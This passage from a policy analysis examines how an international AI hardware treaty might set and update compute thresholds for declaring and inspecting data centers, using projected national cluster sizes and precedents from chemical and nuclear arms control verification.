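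A state can join the possession list only after chips are delivered, and a large site takes many months to build, whereas a developer can rent the chips for a training run. Renting also takes less money. Epoch AI's estimate for Mistral Large starts from a report that the company spent less than 20 million euros on it, while 3,250 H100s cost about $100 million to buy. A run of 10²³ FLOP cost hundreds of thousands of dollars in 2024, which almost any government could afford. The training-run list is shorter than the possession list at the same scale, but the states missing from it could join with little notice.

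The public would also hear of a training run late, because the announcement usually comes after training ends, and some models are never made public. Inspectors under the draft treaty would rely on the declaration that a state must make before a run begins, so their list of states could change before any outsider's did.

States can also drop off the list. Epoch AI's notable models, a broader group with no fixed compute threshold, roughly indicate the turnover. Asia Business Daily's *Korea Listed Among 'Notable AI Models'... Regains Pride but Faces Investment Decline* names seven countries with such a model in 2024. Stanford HAI's chart for 2025 also shows seven places, with the United Kingdom and Hong Kong replacing Israel and Saudi Arabia. South Korea went from one model to five, and France went from three to one.

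A treaty would therefore have to specify how long a state stays open to inspection after a large run. If the period were one year and the threshold 10²⁵ FLOP, then on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, Saudi Arabia would have stopped being open to inspection in March 2025 and France in July, a year after Mistral Large 2. The United States, China and, through Google DeepMind, the United Kingdom would have remained open to inspection. France would still have had its cluster of 4,100 H100e, enough to reach the threshold again in about ten weeks.

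## Choosing the threshold and keeping it current

A treaty on AI hardware might have to last for decades, as Scher and colleagues expect theirs to, and no single threshold is likely to suit it for that long. As chips get faster and data centers get larger, more states rise above a fixed threshold each year. Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips, which creates pressure to lower the threshold.

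### What a fixed threshold does over time

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, so it doubles roughly every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. The signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

If sales keep growing at that rate, the installed stock will too, and after three years it would be almost 16 times as large. A threshold of 100,000 H100e would then be as easy to reach as one of 6,400 was at the start. In the mid-2025 tally, only the United States had a cluster of 100,000 H100e, but six other states had one of at least 6,400 (Germany, Norway, China, Switzerland, Finland and Saudi Arabia). If every state's largest cluster grew 2.5-fold a year, the 100,000 threshold would cover all seven states by mid-2028.

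National holdings grow in jumps. Australia's largest recorded cluster in mid-2025 had 450 H100e. Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's site data, lists a Melbourne data center opening in August 2026 with 18,400 GB300s, or about 46,000 H100e. That one project increased Australia's figure about a hundredfold and brought the number of states known to exceed 10,000 H100e to at least seven.

Much more is under construction. The sites in the same data, most of which are American, had 13.9 million H100e in September 2026 and would have 43 million a year later if every project opened on schedule. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 5.1 million H100e at a single site in late 2028, which is more than the 3.6 million or so that all countries other than the United States and China held at the end of 2025, by the customs estimate.

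### Who would cross if the planned campuses open

Developers usually announce a campus's size in megawatts. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* provides a basis for converting megawatts to H100e. It projects 253,000 H100e for the site's first 200 megawatts in December 2026 and 2.02 million for a full gigawatt in January 2028. That is about 1,270 H100e per megawatt with current chips and 2,020 for the completed site, which would also hold newer chips. The table applies both rates to plans in other countries.

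| State | Plan | Status | Power | H100e if completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Stargate UAE, first two buildings | Commissioning, December 2026 | 200 MW | 0.25 million |
| United Arab Emirates | Stargate UAE, whole site | Projected for January 2028 | 1,000 MW | 2.0 million |
| Saudi Arabia | xAI and HUMAIN data center | Framework agreement | 500 MW | 0.6–1.0 million |
| India | Meta and Reliance, Jamnagar | Announced | 168 MW | 0.2–0.3 million |
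| India | Google, three sites near Visakhapatnam | Planned | 2,500 MW | 3.2–5.1 million |
| South Korea | Largest announced campus | Announced | 3,000 MW | 3.8–6.1 million |
| France | Campus outside Paris | Announced May 2025 | about 1,000 MW | 1.3–2.0 million |

All five states would pass 100,000 H100e, even if the announced figures include cooling, which would lower the estimates by up to 30 per cent. They are less certain to pass a million, and the obstacles differ by country.

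In the UAE, export licences may limit the buildout. Epoch AI notes that reported agreements seem to let G42 or Oracle, or both, acquire 100,000 leading Nvidia chips a year. At 2.5 H100e each, those chips would provide 250,000 H100e, about enough for the first two buildings. Filling the rest of the gigawatt by January 2028 would take another 700,000 such chips in 13 months. Faster chips would reduce that number, but January 2028 looks too early unless the US government raises the allowance. If officials split the wider five-gigawatt campus into separate sites, some of them could also stay below a per-site threshold of a million H100e.

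Saudi Arabia would be very close to a million. Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN* describes the project as xAI's first major computing site outside the United States. HUMAIN, the state-owned AI company, hopes to build more than 6 gigawatts in the coming decade. Semafor's *Saudi data center capacity projected to boom, but financing a challenge* (2026) reports that building half of this would take up to $32 billion in debt, probably more than Saudi banks will lend. It gives a forecast of 1 gigawatt for all Saudi data centers by 2030, while Alshehri, AlFattani and colleagues think the country could exceed 4 gigawatts in a high-growth scenario. Both figures include ordinary servers.

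Google's three planned sites in India would have 2.5 gigawatts of data center capacity, more than the 2.2 gigawatts installed in the whole country in 2025 (The India Forum, 2026). If Google divided the power evenly, each site could hold about a million H100e. The Jamnagar project, reported by iAfrica, is much smaller but would put India above 100,000 H100e even without Google's sites.

The French campus is a joint venture of the national investment bank Bpifrance, the Emirati fund MGX, Mistral and Nvidia (Oladimeji, 2025, *Gigawatt-Scale Data Center Cluster to be Developed Outside Paris, France*). Other European states could cross 100,000 H100e through public spending. The European Union wants five "AI gigafactories", and Sieker gives the official minimum for each as 100,000 H100e. A treaty threshold at that level would therefore cover every country that hosted one, while a threshold of 150,000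 might cover none of them.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, lists gigawatt-scale announcements outside Europe, the United States and China: the South Korean campus and others in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, Canada and Brazil. Its forecast for Europe includes gigawatt projects in France and Portugal by 2031, and sites above 500 megawatts in the Netherlands, Romania, Norway, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom. At 2,020 H100e per megawatt, a 500-megawatt site would hold about a million H100e. Only the United States has a site of that size in December 2026, but 14 states besides the United States and China could have one if developers built everything.

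The same forecast shows much less change in regional shares. It puts Europe at about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power now, 8 per cent in 2028 and slightly above 5 per cent in 2031. By 2031, China goes from 11 to 15 per cent, the United States keeps a little less than 70, and the rest of the world reaches 11. These are shares of electrical power, which overstate China's computing power. A fixed threshold could therefore add a dozen states to the list while the United States still held over two-thirds of the hardware. Forecasts this far ahead are rough, and Europe 2031 assumes that most announced European projects go ahead.

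### Why the threshold may need to fall

Scher and colleagues argue that if the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, the cluster size that inspectors must monitor falls at the same rate. Over three years, a threshold of 100,000 H100e would fall by a factor of 27, to 3,700. The draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100e would fall to 1.8 after two years, less than one GB300, and to 0.6 after three, less than one H100.

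The next table compares a fixed threshold with one that rises as fast as chip sales and one that falls as fast as the compute needed for training. The numbers of states are based on the mid-2025 tally and the assumption that every state's largest cluster grows 2.5-fold a year.

| Threshold in H100e (states covered) | Mid-2025 | Mid-2026 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 100,000 (1) | 100,000 (1) | 100,000 (3) | 100,000 (7) |
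| Rising 2.5-fold a year | 100,000 (1) | 250,000 (1) | 625,000 (1) | 1.6 million (1) |
| Falling threefold a year | 100,000 (1) | 33,000 (3 or 4) | 11,000 (17) | 3,700 (at least 27) |

By mid-2028 the rising threshold is about 420 times the falling one, though both are meant to keep the treaty current. The rising threshold keeps the list of inspected states the same, while the falling one keeps constant the capability someone could reach without inspectors noticing.

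The threshold has to fall if the parties want to prevent any model above some level of capability, but it can rise if they mainly fear whoever is furthest ahead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a "performance effect" that supports letting it rise. Efficiency gains that everyone shares also help the largest developers, who may therefore keep the most capable models. But a smaller developer's model could still be dangerous even if a larger company had a better one.

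A threefold yearly fall is also only an average. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. Another advance of that size would lower the right threshold from 100,000 to 14,000 at once, and Scher and colleagues warn that it might come with little notice.

They propose restricting research into better training methods, so that the threshold doesn't have to keep falling until it covers home computers. They concede that such restrictions are controversial and normally a bad idea. Negotiators who reject the restrictions have to lower the threshold regularly or accept that it will provide less protection each year.

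### Fixed, indexed or ranked

A fixed threshold lets a government tell years ahead whether a planned data center will be inspected. The disadvantage is that the parties have to renegotiate it later. The draft treaty allows changes after it takes effect and deliberately keeps the number of parties needed for a change small. That makes the threshold easier to update, but it would let the United States and China, as the first members of the executive council, change a threshold that binds everyone else.

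A formula for raising the threshold would avoid repeated negotiation, but the parties would have to choose which measure of growth it follows. Chip sales have grown 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months, which is 3.3-fold a year. Over three years, the first rate would multiply a threshold by 16 and the second by 35. These rates may not last. Europe 2031 projects that growth in AI computing power will slow to 1.25-fold a year by 2031. If a treaty raised the threshold 2.5-fold a year while computing power grew only 1.25-fold, the threshold would be eight times too high after three years.

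Defining the threshold as a share of the world's stock would correct for this automatically. One per cent was about 200,000 H100e at the end of 2025 and perhaps 400,000 by autumn 2026, and at most 100 states could hold that share at once. The parties would have to agree on an estimate of the stock, which their own declarations could eventually supply. As the threshold rose, a state could drop off the list without removing any chips, because others had built faster.

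The treaty could cover the *N* largest sites instead of setting a threshold. Scher and Thiergart suggest that, if all goes well, inspectors might need to watch only the world's 50 largest data centers. With a fixed number of sites, the inspectors' workload would stay about the same every year, and nobody would have to forecast growth.

Inspecting only the 50 largest sites would leave out a lot of hardware, though. Epoch AI's list of 99 data centers covers about 46 per cent of the world's AI compute. If that list includes the 50 largest sites, those 50 must hold between 23 and 46 per cent of the total, so more than half would go uninspected. China's Horinger campus might not make the top 50, since dozens of American sites are probably larger. Owners could also split a large site into two smaller ones to lower its rank. The inspectorate would also need reliable figures for many smaller sites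 to know which ones rank in the top 50.

### Separate thresholds for declaring and inspecting

The Chemical Weapons Convention, with 193 member states, sets one threshold for declaring a chemical plant and usually a higher one for routine inspections. It sorts chemicals into schedules by how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them. For the scheduled chemicals that industry produces or uses, the annual quantities are:

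| Chemicals | Declaration above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2: the incapacitating agent BZ | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2: other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2: precursors | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3: chemicals with large commercial uses | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The inspection threshold is seven to ten times the declaration threshold. An AI treaty with the same ratio might require declarations at 10,000 H100e and inspections at 100,000. Inspectors would learn from the declarations which sites were growing towards the higher threshold, and could more easily notice an operator with several medium-sized clusters.

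Two other features of the convention would be useful here. A Schedule 2 plant counts if it exceeded the threshold in any of the previous three years or is expected to in the next one, so a brief drop in output doesn't remove it. The convention also limits how many inspections a state receives each year at Schedule 3 plants and other plants that make organic chemicals. The combined limit is three plus 5 per cent of the state's declared sites, with a maximum of 20. The inspectorate picks the sites largely at random.

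Under that formula, a state with three AI sites could receive three visits a year and a state with 100 could receive eight. The burden on governments would be fairly even, but inspectors could reach every site in the small state and only 8% of those in the large one. This seems poorly suited to AI chips, because a few countries hold most of them. The cap would make more sense if it applied to medium-sized sites but not to those above the higher threshold.

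Nuclear safeguards offer a different model for states with very little to inspect. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* But roughly 100 states have a small quantities protocol, which suspends most detailed safeguards procedures. To qualify, a state must have no nuclear material in a facility and stay below set amounts, such as 10 tonnes of natural uranium.

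Under the original protocol, the agency could not easily check whether a state qualified. In 2005 the IAEA's board revised the standard text. States with the new version must submit an initial report on their material and can receive inspectors. The board also stopped offering the protocol to states that plan a nuclear facility. A similar arrangement could spare most governments routine AI inspections. ITU counts more than 150 countries without a data center of the kind that advanced AI development needs. Each could file a short declaration and accept an occasional visit, and the full rules would apply once it planned a large site. The planning stage is the right time to end the exemption because capacity can grow quickly, as Australia's did from 450 H100e to 46,000.

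### A few large sites or a wide net

A high threshold keeps inspections manageable. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years to check what left the gate. Stationing 30 inspectors at each of 50 data centers would take 1,500 people, but the organization that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention has only about 100 inspectors. Hiring would be difficult too. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put international inspectors' pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

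Some inspections could also expose secret code or data. Security cameras reveal little about what a customer is doing, but other methods require inspectors to rerun part of a site's work. Limiting those methods to the largest sites would spare hospitals, universities and small companies.

The main argument for monitoring many sites is that states could otherwise evade inspection. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run that needs 100,000 H100s and is split across 20 data centers with 5,000 each. Even if splitting the run made it 30 per cent more expensive, a government that wanted to break the treaty could afford it. They also think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips if it already had the chips. They expect inspectors will need to monitor many more sites than the top 50, especially as time passes.

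That conclusion assumes a well-funded state determined to cheat, so it is less persuasive for a first agreement meant to let rivals see each other's largest projects. Governments could also reduce the number of sites to inspect by moving chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest tax incentives or infrastructure support for universities and small companies that put their chips in large shared data centers, where fewer inspectors could monitor more hardware.

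How much risk a small site poses depends on the training limit. Australia's Virga, a research cluster with 450 H100e, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft treaty's threshold for banning training, in about 65 days at 40 per cent utilization, but it would need almost 18 years to reach 10²⁶. Inspecting Virga therefore makes sense only under the 10²⁴ limit.

The threshold also affects who has a reason to sign. A limit of 500,000 H100e per site would for now subject only the United States, and possibly Malaysia, to inspection. China could accept it without facing immediate inspections, and American negotiators would get almost nothing in return. Applying the same limit to national totals would cover both the United States and China, which has an estimated 2 million H100e. A threshold of 100,000 per site would soon cover both countries too, but it would also cover Malaysia and the UAE, which mainly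 host other countries' companies and might reasonably want a say in the rules.

A threshold of 1,000 H100e spreads the obligations over more than 20 states, including most of the large European economies, Japan and India. That is more reciprocal, but an American site with a million H100e and a Danish one with a few thousand would have the same formal duty. Two thresholds would work better than one, because many states could share the duty to declare while only the sites with the most compute faced the more intrusive inspections. The low threshold could fall as training methods improve, and the high one could rise with the world's stock of chips to keep the number of inspected sites manageable. The gap between the thresholds would widen quickly, so inspectors would need to make some random visits to sites that fall within it.

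### Whose inspectors

The length of the list also affects who should carry out inspections. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University that covers 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution 47.4 per cent of the time, about ten times the bilateral rate.

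The likely reason is that inspections are harder to coordinate when more states take part. Two states that inspect each other have two inspection relationships to manage, while seven states that all inspect one another have 42, and 27 states have 702. A single inspectorate needs only one relationship with each state, and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. Still, institutions did the inspecting in slightly less than half of the multilateral cases, so the record doesn't show that a multilateral treaty needs an inspectorate.

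If a high national threshold covered only the United States and China, precedent would favor each country sending its own inspectors to the other. In the database, only bilateral treaties forbid interference with another state's satellites and other monitoring systems (ten clauses) or ban concealment (seven clauses). A US-China treaty could copy that language to protect satellite monitoring of data centers.

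At 1,000 or 10,000 H100e, a common inspectorate looks much more practical. Institutional inspectors have also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as national ones, and such monitoring would help with many modest sites. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organization that would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud services, investigate anomalies in person, and routinely visit the largest facilities.

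Both models are harder to apply to a short list that includes host states. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives American and Chinese inspectors a central role everywhere. This requires far fewer inspection relationships than having every party inspect every other, but it would send American and Chinese officials into Malaysian and Emirati buildings without giving Malaysia or the UAE the same access in return. Those governments would probably find inspectors from a common institution easier to accept, even if only four states were on the list.

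Inspectors would visit states below the threshold only after a challenge. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that governments tend not to request a challenge inspection when the suspected violator has a great power as its patron. The researchers would let anomalies in computing activity trigger an inspection without an accusation from another state. A treaty with a higher threshold would depend more on such a trigger, because more of the world's chips would be outside routine inspection.
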